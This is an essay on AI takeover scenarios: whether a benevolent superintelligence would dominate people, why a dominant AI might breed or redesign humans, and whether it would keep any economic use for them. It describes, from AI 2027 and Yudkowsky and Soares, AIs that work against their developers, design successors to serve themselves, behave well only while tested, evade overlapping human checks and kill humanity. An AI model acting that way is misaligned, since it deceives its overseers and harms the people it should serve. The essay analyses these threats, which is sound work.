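Luck uses a plane flight to explain why this matters. Most people will board a plane despite a small risk of a crash, because they expect to arrive safely. But if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, nobody would need to work out the odds before refusing to board. If Sparrow is right, friendly AI is like the hijacking, and we don't need to estimate how likely an unfriendly one is. Sparrow concludes that a real risk of superintelligence is a reason to stop the research that might produce it.

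Luck notes that this works only if the alternatives to boarding are no worse. Much of the disagreement between Sparrow and Hinton comes from comparing life under a friendly AI with different alternatives. Sparrow compares it with a world that has no superintelligence. Hinton, who thinks AI's potential benefits are too great to abandon the technology, compares it with living under, or being killed by, an AI that doesn't care about people. They could both be right, because guardianship could be much better than extinction and much worse than self-government. Which comparison matters in practice depends on whether governments can stop superintelligence from being built.

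### Could people make rules for the AI and enforce them?

The third premise would be false if the AI had to obey rules that people could enforce. Governments already do something similar with central banks. Politicians may not understand every detail of a bank's economic models, but they can hire other economists who do, question the governor and, in the end, change the law.

Sparrow would answer that the final check on any government is its citizens' ability to overthrow it. A superintelligence could presumably outwit anyone who tried. People would still depend on its willingness to follow any rules that it could break with impunity.

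Rost's analysis mostly supports Sparrow. Rost tests a superintelligence with limited governing powers against six requirements, including accountability and people's ability to correct it or shut it down, and finds structural failures on four. Rost thinks better institutions could probably fix two of these, by limiting the AI's scope and making the arrangement hold up under stress. The other two are harder to fix. Citizens couldn't follow the AI's reasons for its actions, and a permanent gap in ability would keep them dominated. The safeguards would also tend to fail together. An auditor, a judge and a journalist can each catch a dishonest official independently, but if none of them can understand what an AI is doing, all three will miss the same abuse.

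Several AIs might restrain one another, as the Minds do in Banks's novels. Sparrow could reply that people would then depend on the goodwill of a group instead of an individual. Ordinary citizens are in a partly similar position, since none could overthrow a government alone and each relies on soldiers, judges and neighbours to resist a tyrant. But those allies are roughly their equals and would have to live under the same tyranny, whereas a group of AIs might have no such reason to take people's side. Still, Pettit treats freedom from domination as a matter of degree, and rival AIs that made abuse harder would be worth having even if people controlled none of them.

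If people really could enforce the rules, they could overrule the AI, so it would no longer be dominant. This reply therefore offers a good alternative to guardianship but doesn't defend it.

### Could the AI's goals be fixed?

Suppose instead that engineers built an AI that would always want what is good for people and could never change its own goals. The original complaint was that a ruling AI could withdraw its kindness at will, and this one could not.

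Sparrow first argues that an AI able to harm people if it wanted to would dominate them even if it never wanted to. He accepts that people could stay free if the AI's design made it impossible for it to want to act against them. But he doubts that a machine with such limits would be a genuine agent, or that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Luck has a good reply to the doubt about agency, which is that most people couldn't form a desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less than agents.

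The practical doubt is more serious, and Hinton's worry about self-rewriting code is a version of it. Sparrow adds that making the goals permanent would also make any mistakes in them permanent. If the engineers had a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people, nobody could correct it later.

Sparrow may even have conceded too much. On Pettit's account, interference is arbitrary unless the people it affects control it, and fixing the AI's goals wouldn't give them that control. If the engineers had decided that a good life includes plenty of exercise and no alcohol, the AI would still be enforcing their opinion two centuries later. People would be safe from the AI's whims but permanently ruled by the engineers' decisions. An AI whose fixed goal was to do what living people decided would avoid this, if anyone could build it, though it would be closer to a servant than a guardian.

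### Is freedom worth the cost?

Luck mostly accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks whether that would be so bad. He compares such an AI to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and people could neither control nor remove him. Sparrow's premises would therefore also imply that people should want God not to exist. Many people, including some who don't believe in God, would find that conclusion hard to accept.

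Sparrow could accept that being ruled by God would also be objectionable. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hoped there was no God. Or Sparrow could say that the cases differ, because philosophers who discuss God usually define him as perfectly good, while fallible engineers would build a friendly AI. Luck also cites research in which thinking about God made people more favourable to AI, so the comparison may appeal to people partly for reasons unrelated to logic.

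Luck's other argument uses two imagined futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich, decadent and frightened, and people decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. In the first, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or enslaves all other sentient life. In the second, the AI stops the attack. The second is plainly better, even though the AI dominates people. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as possible while leaving room for a ruler that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

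The story works because its readers know that the AI is right, which the people in it would not know. An AI with mistaken moral views would overrule them just as firmly, and they would have no better chance of stopping it. It also isn't clear how anyone could confine such a ruler to preventing atrocities, since an AI strong enough to stop an interstellar war could do almost anything else. Luck recognises the difficulty and isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

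Saving children from dying of preventable diseases is a stronger reason to accept domination than Luck's example of the aliens. Sparrow allows that people might in some circumstances do well to become an AI's pets, but wants them to recognise this as a threat and to weigh the loss of their freedom. He could also say that welfare under a guardian is less secure than it looks, because the AI could take back whatever it had given, or even alter people until they were content with less.

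A parent with a dying child would surely accept a cure from a ruler who might become cruel in a hundred years, and it would be hard to call that a mistake. The case for refusing is much stronger if people could get the cure from AI systems they still controlled, even several years later. Defenders of guardianship therefore need to show that the benefits depend on the AI ruling people. Curing a disease takes knowledge, which a doctor can supply without governing anyone. Ending war is a better example for them, since it probably requires the power to overrule governments.

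### Children, pets, patients and citizens

People already depend on others who know more or have more power, and they accept some of these arrangements without feeling degraded.

| Who depends | Does the dependence end? | Who can contest it? |
|---|---|---|
| A child on its parents | Yes, normally in adulthood | Relatives, social workers and courts, and increasingly the child |
| A pet on its owner | Rarely before death | Other humans, through animal-welfare law |
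| A patient on a doctor | Usually, on recovery or a change of doctor | The patient, or relatives and courts if the patient is unconscious |
| A citizen on a government | Seldom altogether, but particular governments fall | Citizens, through elections, courts and protest |
| A person on a guardian AI | Only if the AI allows it | Nobody with the power to overrule the AI |

Parents' power over children is the best precedent for guardianship. Luck draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing every chance of misusing it would deprive children of good care and closeness with their parents, which matter more. But Gheaus also wants the least dominating arrangement that still gives children these things, and parents normally raise children to become independent. Luck doesn't claim that adult humans are too immature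 to govern themselves. A guardian AI that followed the parental model would have to prepare people to take over from it, which they might never be able to do if it kept getting smarter.

Life under a guardian AI would be less safe than the usual comparison to a pet suggests. A dog can't complain to anyone, but its owner lives among other humans who can report cruelty and take the dog away. These people are as clever as the owner and can usually tell when a dog is starving. People under a guardian AI would have no such protectors unless other AIs took an interest in them.

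A patient under general anaesthetic is helpless but may have chosen that freely. Humanity might likewise vote to hand power to a guardian AI, after a long debate and with good evidence that it was kind. But the patient agreed to one operation and expects to wake in a few hours, able to complain or sue. A vote for permanent guardianship would also bind people who had opposed it and everyone born afterwards.

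## Why an AI might breed or redesign humans

A guardian AI would have little reason to decide who has children with whom unless it wanted people to be different. Writers who imagine this disagree about why it would want that. Some think the AI would want people to be more useful or easier to manage. Others describe an AI whose training left it with a drive that only something like a human can satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that would like humanity to survive, but with changes.

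Nobody has observed an AI trying to breed or redesign people, and no experiment shows that a more capable one would try to. But biologists know a good deal about breeding animals for docility, so we can roughly estimate how long such a project would take and what it might achieve.

### Useful and docile people

*Are we the Wolves now?*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2025, suggests that a superintelligence might selectively breed people instead of killing them, much as people bred wolves into golden retrievers. It describes four kinds of trait the AI could favour. One is compliance, found in agreeable people who don't much mind being powerless. Another is specialised intelligence, with some people bred to recognise patterns, some for mathematical intuition and the rest for social harmony. The AI might also favour calm people who rarely feel deep dissatisfaction, or bodies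 that resist disease and use less energy.

These traits would suit different purposes. A caste of mathematicians makes sense only if the AI wants work from people, whereas calm and compliance would suit an AI that only wanted them not to cause trouble. Docility would probably come first in either case. Farmers need docile animals whether they keep them for milk, meat or protection, because animals that bite or run away are hard to breed for any other trait.

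In the essay, the AI takes over reproduction gradually. It first steers people with the traits it likes toward one another, much as a dating service might. It then introduces genetic changes as a way to prevent disease, which would seem ordinary to parents who already choose among embryos. Eventually natural reproduction dies out and the AI manages every birth.

The essay is much weaker on what the AI would gain. An AI that could control every birth would already be so powerful that human resistance would hardly threaten it. Docile people would be most valuable to an AI that had not yet secured its position, but such an AI could not openly run a breeding programme. It would also have quicker methods than breeding. One commenter pointed out that an AI could shape people psychologically through conversation, by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. Breeding for docility seems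 to make sense only for an AI that plans over centuries and wants people to stay manageable without constant attention, and even then only if it finds people worth the resources needed to keep them.

### An audience for the AI

A stranger motive appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025. In its "race" ending, a fictional American company keeps using a system called Agent-4 after its safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. Agent-4 designs a successor to serve its own interests instead of the company's. That successor makes a deal with its Chinese rival, and a joint system replaces them both. In mid-2030 the joint system decides that people are in the way of its factories. It kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to hunt down the survivors.

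By 2035, laboratories and data centres cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves" live among them. They sit in office-like rooms all day, looking at reports of what is going on and excitedly approving of everything.

The scenario includes a mechanism that could explain why Agent-4 makes these creatures. Developers train an AI on a huge range of tasks and reinforce whatever earns high scores. Some habits help with almost any task, such as gathering information, acquiring resources, and impressing or flattering people. At first the AI does these things because it has reasoned that they will help it do its job. Repeating that reasoning every time uses computation, so training gradually removes it, and the AI goes on seeking those things for their own sake. An AI that had come to want approval like this might manufacture creatures to supply it. Kokotajlo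 and colleagues write only that the creatures satisfy "some of Agent-4's drives", so the connection with flattery is an inference, though it fits the rest of the story.

The comparison with corgis is slightly misleading because corgis descend from wolves through an unbroken line of living animals, whereas in *AI 2027* the AI kills the humans first and makes the creatures afterwards. It stores human genomes and some brain scans, so it needs no living people. In this ending, everyone alive today is replaced by vaguely human creatures.

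Yudkowsky and Soares tell similar stories in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Scott Alexander, who also helped write *AI 2027*, summarises them in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. A company trains a chatbot named Mink to keep users engaged, and Mink becomes superintelligent. In the simplest version, it cages people and forces them to chat all day and express constant delight. With one small complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and makes some. With another, certain strings of nonsense satisfy it better than any conversation, and it spends eternity having its artificial partners send them. Mink might also prefer angry partners to happy ones.

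Humans survive only in the version without complications, and even those caged humans would be safe only until Mink discovered something it liked better. Yudkowsky and Soares call that version a stupid toy example and expect a real AI to have many complications. A drive of this type could therefore give an AI a reason to create something resembling people, but it would be a poor reason to keep the people who already exist.

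### People with the AI's corrections

An AI that wanted humans to survive might still change them. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on their book's website, in reply to people who hope that a superintelligence would spare humanity a small share of the universe.

If an AI had a real preference for preserving humans, but only as one preference among millions, it would try to satisfy the others too, and a superintelligence could satisfy many of them together. People who love nature also have other preferences, but they lack the power to satisfy so many at once. If they could, many would remove the mosquitoes that kill children. They might also remove the larvae that eat other animals alive, or make them anaesthetize their victims first. They would still believe they had preserved nature. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would probably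 want to make its own changes to humanity before preserving it, and they doubt the results would be pleasant.

Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of how an AI could care about humans a little without leaving them a good future. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, when its training began, no matter how much later generations had outgrown them. It might seem to let humanity develop freely while nudging each change toward its own odd tastes. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that these examples "aren't predictions". They expect that a superintelligence would not preserve people in any form.

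Some conservationists, however, value a wilderness because people have not altered it, and they would leave its parasites alone. An AI could value humans in the same way, as creatures that choose for themselves what to become, and editing them would then destroy what it valued. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in principle care about people in the right way, but they call this a narrow target that developers in a hurry are unlikely to hit. Even a preference for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong if, for example, the AI granted every wish without safeguards and somebody wished for the end of humanity.

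The argument therefore depends on what the AI would want to preserve. Altered humans would satisfy an AI that wanted there to be humans, but not one that wanted the people now alive, and their descendants, to run their own lives. Nobody knows which of these preferences training would be more likely to produce, or whether it would produce either.

Of the motives writers have proposed, this one leads most directly to domestication, because it gives the AI a reason to maintain a human population for a very long time. Zoos already choose mates for their pandas to preserve the species. An AI with this motive might also make people happier than they are now. The harder question is whether people designed to be content would have lost anything.

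### How fast breeding would change people

The earlier calculation about an AI handed down from parent to child used a formula known as the breeder's equation, which breeders usually write as:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, R is the change in a trait per generation, h² is the trait's heritability, and S is the selection differential, or how far the parents' average is above the population's. A dominant AI could make S much larger by deciding who has children.

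Suppose an AI scored everyone for docility and allowed only the most docile fifth to become parents. If docility follows a bell curve, the average member of that fifth is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation's average would rise by 0.4 × 1.4, or 0.56 standard deviations. Five generations, at 25 years each, would take about 125 years and raise the average by about 2.8 standard deviations. The average person would then be more docile than about 99.7 per cent of people today.

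| Share allowed to have children | S (standard deviations) | Rise per generation | Rise after 125 years | Children each couple needs to keep numbers steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 4 |
| A fifth | 1.40 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 10 |
| A twentieth | 2.06 | 0.82 | 4.1 | 40 |

The last column shows one reason why an AI could not speed up selective breeding much by allowing fewer people to have children. If only a twentieth of people had children, each couple would need to have forty to stop the population shrinking.

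The figures are illustrative. Human docility is not a single well-defined trait with an agreed measure, and the heritability of 0.4 and the generation length of 25 years are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that heritability and the spread of the trait stay constant for over a century, although strong selection uses up genetic variation and usually slows further change. It leaves out upbringing, which could raise or lower the average.

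Breeding people for docility also assumes that the AI can tell who is docile. If people knew that only the compliant could have children, they would have a strong reason to fake compliance, and some very stubborn people would do it well. The AI would then be breeding partly for the ability to deceive it. It would catch many of these people by watching them closely for years, and might catch nearly all of them if it could read temperament from brains or genes.

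### The Siberian foxes

The best evidence that selection can make a mammal tame comes from foxes. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began testing whether breeding foxes for tameness alone would make them resemble dogs. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who led the work after his death, described the method in *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999). Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. Every month an experimenter offered each pup food by hand while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were seven or eight months old, the staff graded them for tameness and bred only the tamest, in later years typically 4 or 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. The staff did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that they would not learn to be tame.

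In the sixth generation some pups began to whimper for attention and lick the experimenters like dogs. Such pups, which the researchers called the "domesticated elite", made up 2 per cent of that generation, 18 per cent of the tenth and 35 per cent of the twentieth. By 1999, after 30 to 35 generations and 45,000 foxes, the share was 70 to 80 per cent. *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, by Trut and the biologist Lee Alan Dugatkin, still put it at about 70 per cent in 2017, although the foxes had become even friendlier since 1999.

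To test whether the change was genetic, Trut moved embryos between tame mothers and mothers from a separate line bred for aggression. The pups behaved like their genetic mothers. In one litter, tame pups that could barely walk rushed to the cage door to greet people while their aggressive foster mother growled, picked them up by the neck and threw them back into the nest.

The breeder's equation allows a rough comparison with the human example. Trut's group found that genes accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against an experimenter. Breeding from the shares of males and females that Trut reports gives an average S of about 1.75, so the predicted rise is about 0.6 standard deviations per generation, close to the 0.56 for people. But the foxes produced a new generation every year, while the same 58 generations would take humans about 1,450 years.

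The experiment is famous partly for the claim that selecting for tameness also produced floppy ears, curly tails and white patches, though that claim matters little here. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the foxes back to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept them since the 1880s. The island's foxes were already unusually friendly, and some had white patches or floppy ears decades before Belyaev began. In 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start the industry in Russia. In many retellings, the experiment begins with wild foxes, but Belyaev himself never claimed this.

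Lord and colleagues accept that the differences between the tame foxes and others are inherited. They think the change came quickly because the farm foxes already carried the necessary genetic variation. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL*, a genetic study of the tame and aggressive lines, draws the same conclusion from the rapid early response. The anthropologist Melinda Zeder defended the older view in a letter, *Straw Foxes* (2020). Replying to other critics in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson argued that tameness is the only trait all domesticated animals share, and that they share it because people define domestication by tameness.

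Belyaev started with farm foxes, which matters for any comparison with people. He also tried river otters caught in the wild, but few bred in captivity and the experiment ended. An AI that began with humans would probably be in a better position than he was with the otters. People already live crowded together among strangers, mostly without violence, and they vary widely in how readily they submit to authority. Selection could act on that variation, as it did with the farm foxes.

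Even successful breeding for docility leaves much of an animal's nature unchanged. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* explains that domestication mostly changes how easily something triggers a behaviour and leaves the basic drives alone. When researchers bred junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people, the birds became calmer but were just as keen to perch and bathe in dust. If humans responded the same way, people bred for docility might still want privacy, children of their own and a say in how they lived, but would be slower to fight for them.

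### Why design would be faster than breeding

An AI that wanted deeper or faster changes would have to work on genes directly. A breeder must wait for each generation to grow up before choosing the next parents, and can only recombine the genetic variants those parents carry. *Are we the Wolves now?* mentions gene editing, laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, and artificial wombs as ways around these limits. Editing could introduce a variant that no living person has. With laboratory-grown eggs and sperm, five rounds of embryo selection at six months each would take two and a half years, compared with 125 years for five generations of ordinary breeding. Artificial wombs would allow a couple to have forty children without the woman carrying each pregnancy.

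These rounds would gain less than rounds of ordinary breeding if the AI could not predict temperament well from DNA, because it would be choosing among embryos whose behavior it could not observe. It would also need to know which genes cause docility. After 58 generations of fox breeding, researchers had traced many of the relevant differences to stretches of DNA on fox chromosome 12, but they had not identified a list of changes that someone could copy into another animal.

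A superintelligence might work out the rest, perhaps by experimenting on thousands of children at once. But unless it could simulate a whole human life, it would have to wait about twenty years to see how the first group turned out as adults. Design would then take a generation or two, compared with five or more for breeding. The creatures in *AI 2027* appear within about five years of the end of humanity, which assumes the AI could get a new kind of mind right almost on the first attempt.

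Redesigning humans would appeal to such an AI mainly because it might change drives that breeding leaves intact. The philosopher Maarten Boudry recalls a cow in one of Douglas Adams's comic novels that wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to diners. Farmers have never bred an animal like that, and cattle still kick and bellow at slaughter after thousands of years of domestication. Boudry offers the cow as a model for AI because he thinks developers should aim for machines that never mind being switched off. A human with the cow's temperament would be a perfect instrument for a dominant AI because they would never want to leave.

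### Are humans the breeders?

In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, Boudry argues that people expect AI to seek dominance because they imagine a creature like themselves. Humans and gorillas evolved by natural selection, which tends to produce selfish and aggressive animals. Intelligence alone doesn't supply goals, so a very intelligent machine might do nothing.

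Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety disagrees, because companies and armies compete to build AI, which favours some systems over others. He considers this a form of natural selection and expects it to make AI selfish. Boudry agrees that selection can act on software, but thinks dog breeding is a better comparison. Breeders get rid of dogs that attack people, and companies rush to change a chatbot when they find it encouraging suicide. In both cases people decide which ones reproduce, which is Boudry's test for domestication. In a talk of the same title, however, he warned that AIs could become very dangerous if people let them "go feral" and evolve without human control.

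In February 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen made a different comparison to dogs in *The canine model of AGI*, published on Marginal Revolution. He suggested that babies and dogs already manipulate humans with superhuman skill. Dogs prospered by pleasing people, who fed them, worked with them and helped them breed. Cowen expects chatbots to prosper in the same way, with users recommending the ones they like best, companies making more of those, and people growing so fond of them that they buy them things. He wonders why so many people assume that humans and AI would have nothing to gain from trading with each other.

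Boudry's point about dominance is a good answer to the idea that a clever AI would enslave people because clever creatures want to rule, but it doesn't address the other motives. The AI in *AI 2027* gets its drives from being trained to succeed at tasks, and the AI that prefers edited humans is fond of them. Either could act on its motives without an instinct for dominance if it had enough power.

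A deeper problem with both versions of the dog comparison is that people select an AI for how it behaves, which need not give it the goals they intended. A passage from Darwin, which Boudry quotes for another purpose, describes the difficulty well: "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Evolution selected humans for having children but gave them a taste for sex, food and status, and people now use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI, so a chatbot selected for pleasing people might want whatever happened to go along with pleasing them during its training, as Mink does.

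Unlike a fox under observation, which doesn't know what the test is for, Agent-4 in *AI 2027* can tell when its developers are testing it and behaves well until the test ends. Selection for good behaviour then favours an AI that wants to look good about as much as one that wants to be good. An AI breeding humans for compliance would have similar trouble weeding out rebels who could pretend to comply.

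Boudry could reply that the foxes turned out as their breeders hoped. The breeders judged them only on how they reacted to people at their cages, yet the foxes were also affectionate in settings nobody had tested. Trut moved into a house with one of them, Pushinka, who slept at her feet and waited at the window for her to come home. But one evening Pushinka heard footsteps, ran at the night guard and barked like a guard dog. It was the only time Trut saw her behave aggressively toward a person. Trut took this as a sign of loyalty, and nobody was hurt. A similar surprise from a system much more capable than its keepers could be harder to dismiss.

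Boudry's test of who controls reproduction is still useful, because an AI would probably gain control over making new AIs well before it could control human births. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gains this control in the autumn of 2027, when it designs its successor to suit itself. The company's managers still approve each new system and believe they are in charge. More than two years pass before the AI does anything to a human body.

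## Whether a dominant AI would have any lasting use for people

An AI powerful enough to breed people for some purpose could probably also build something that served the purpose better. Yudkowsky and Soares think this holds for almost any purpose, so they expect a misaligned superintelligence to discard people instead of using them. Critics reply that AI would need people to do physical work for a time, and that keeping people alive would take so few of its resources that it might do so whether or not they were useful.

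### An AI that loves symmetry

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that cares about symmetry. They argue that it would not protect people for the left-right symmetry of their bodies, because it could rearrange their atoms into something far more symmetrical. It also would not protect them for making car wheels, which are more symmetrical than people, because it could build factories that made wheels faster. They say an optimist who expected otherwise would be making the same mistake as *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods for their heat and electricity. A human body gives off no more energy than it takes in as food, so the machines would do better to burn the food.

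They then suppose, in the optimist's favor, that the AI values an odd kind of symmetry on which humans score very highly. The people now alive would still not be the best humans for its purpose. It could clone the most symmetrical of them, or engineer better ones, and keep them wherever storing them took the fewest resources. Farmers have treated chickens in much the same way. Nobody has a cheaper way to make an egg, so chickens survive in enormous numbers, but many live in miserable conditions. Breeders have also produced meat birds with breasts so heavy that some cannot walk.

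Yudkowsky and Soares chose symmetry because it sounds less noble than truth or beauty, which makes the error easier to see. Musk's company xAI hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity will value people, since people discover truths and are interesting. But people are far from the most efficient source of truths either. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared at least a little about people themselves.

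How long a dominant AI had a use for people would depend on how well it could make substitutes for them. Cattle farming is about ten thousand years old, and companies are only now trying to make beef without cows, because animals still do some chemistry that engineers can't copy cheaply. People could likewise stay useful to an AI for as long as its engineering fell short of biology in some respect, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect that to be long.

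### Trade and the cost of staying alive

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will make people worthless is the principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its lead is bigger in some jobs than in others. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*.

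| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To have 30 hotdogs and 30 buns without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To have the same with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hotdogs and buns, but its lead is bigger in buns. If it bakes 60 buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, both countries get the same food for less work.

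These sums count hours of labour but not the cost of keeping the workers alive. Suppose a Sylvanian makes ten hotdogs a day, needs the value of three to live on, and rents the field that supplies the ingredients. Then Freedonia builds machines that could earn the value of twenty hotdogs a day from the same field. No landlord will now rent it out for less than that, and the Sylvanian makes only ten. He is still relatively better at hotdogs than at buns, but he can't afford to make either. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where colonists could often gain more by taking land than by trading with the people who lived on it.

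Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, reaches a similar result with a textbook formula for the wage in a competitive market:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b

L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a and b, both between 0 and 1, measure how strongly output responds to labour and to capital. An AI that can do every human job in effect adds to L. If a is 0.6 and nothing else changes, a hundredfold increase in labour cuts the wage to about 16 per cent of what it was. If capital also grows a hundredfold and b is 0.3, the wage falls only to 63 per cent. It still falls because a and b add up to less than 1, as they can when output also depends on an input in fixed supply, such as land.

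Better technology pushes wages up, and Barnett thinks it could outweigh these effects for many years. He expects innovation to slow eventually as it nears physical limits. In January 2025 he guessed that human wages had a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

Barnett stresses that people could still live well on dividends, state support or charity. Under a dominant AI, these would last only as long as the AI respected human property and institutions. Such an AI could also force people to work without wages, and would gain from this whenever they produced more than it spent on feeding, housing and guarding them. Forced labour could therefore continue after free people could no longer earn a decent living, but it would end once upkeep cost more than the work was worth.

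### What happened to the horses

The United States had roughly 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Farmers sold their animals, many for slaughter, and bred few replacements because tractors and lorries did the same work for less than the price of keeping a horse, not because anyone had turned against horses. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some work, but that work didn't earn enough to pay for their hay. Soares observes in *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post on LessWrong, that the remaining horses are there because some people like having them.

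Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that AI is unlikely to replace people the way engines replaced horses. Engines beat horses by about the same margin at every job, whereas AI is far better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, which leaves people room to specialise. People, unlike horses, can also use new tools. And people own the AI systems and will spend much of the proceeds on things other people make, such as restaurant meals and handmade goods.

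These are good reasons to doubt that ordinary automation would make people unemployable. They are much weaker in the case of a dominant AI, because people would no longer control the wealth it produced. New tools would help human workers only until the AI could use the same tools better itself. Specialisation would still raise how much a person could produce, but Tabarrok accepts that the price of those goods might fall faster than output rose. He also says that cleverer robots without much other technological progress would be bad for human workers, though he thinks that combination unlikely.

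A toy model in the discussion of *Learning more from horse employment history* compares how fast two kinds of technology improve, tools that make people more productive and full automation. In the model, people can stay employed at wages above subsistence indefinitely if the tools improve fast enough. If they improve by 1 or 2 per cent a year while full automation improves by 10 per cent or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete. A dominant AI would decide which kind of technology to invest in.

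### Half an acre of cropland

The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland and a little over eight billion people, or close to 2,000 square metres (about half an acre) per person. A solar farm in a sunny place yields around 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over a full year, so one covering the same half-acre would supply about 20 kilowatts. One of Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, which went on sale in 2024, draws about 1 kilowatt, so the land that feeds one person could power about twenty of these chips.

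The inputs are reasonable but tend to favour the chips. A British solar farm yields nearer 5 watts per square metre, and cooling and networking can raise a chip's power consumption by half. With both corrections, the half-acre runs six or seven chips. The cropland figure errs the other way because it leaves out pasture, which takes up about twice as much land as crops.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the panels would deliver 200 times as much power as the person who ate the crops would use. To be worth the land, that person would have to be more useful to the AI than twenty chips.

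Land does not limit AI today, however. Twenty of those chips cost more than half a million dollars, while half an acre of American cropland costs about three thousand. An AI would also fill the deserts before it used cropland. The Sahara alone, at 10 watts per square metre, would yield about 90 terawatts, four to five times what humanity now uses from all sources.

That margin could disappear quickly. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. If its energy use grew at the same rate, the Sahara would cover little more than two years of growth. Binder expects electricity to grow more slowly at first, doubling in about four years and again in two more. Either way, farmland could come under pressure within a decade or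 two of full automation.

### While robots are scarce

A superintelligence that took over tomorrow would still need people for much of its physical work, because few humanoid robots exist. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 of them in 2025, mostly for research or marketing. People still dig the ore, repair the power lines and run the chip factories that every AI depends on.

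*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, describes how an AI might use those people. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, or perhaps just use their phones. The AI would watch what each worker did, give advice in real time and coordinate thousands of jobs under one plan. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Individual workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times, and output would double again as people who had lost desk jobs took up manual work. They note that people might lose their freedom as a result.

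Davidson and Hadshar don't say how many years this stage would last, but their other figures allow a rough estimate. They think robots that build robots could at first double in number about once a year. If there were five million robots at the start, each able to replace one worker, and two billion people did manual work, the robots would match them after eight or nine doublings, or nearly nine years at a steady pace. But they expect growth to speed up, with its rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the rate doubled after every three, the robots would catch up in about five years.

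Getting the first five million would also take time. Denain and Rivière think that if enormous demand for capable robots arrived at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The main shortage would be of reducers, the precision gears between a robot's motors and its joints. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human managers run the factories, so an AI might go faster. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's essay *How quickly could robots scale up?* guesses that production would reach a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence. Without such a speedup, the AI would need people to do physical work for something like a decade.

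People would probably stop being cheaper than robots before robots matched them in number. Todd puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 when factories make perhaps 10,000 a year, and assumes that costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of production. At ten million a year, a robot would cost around $11,000. Over three years of use, that is about $10 a day, or a little over $3 per eight-hour shift if the robot works around the clock. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty is $3 a day. An AI that gave people only bare subsistence would then save almost nothing by using them instead of robots, unless the robots needed a lot of repair.

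A dominant AI might have a lasting use for people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about this. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Lee gives that less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he allows a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. He points out that a robot isn't worth its price if its elbow motor wears out every week, whereas a cut finger heals by itself. Experienced workers also know things about their machines that nobody has written down.

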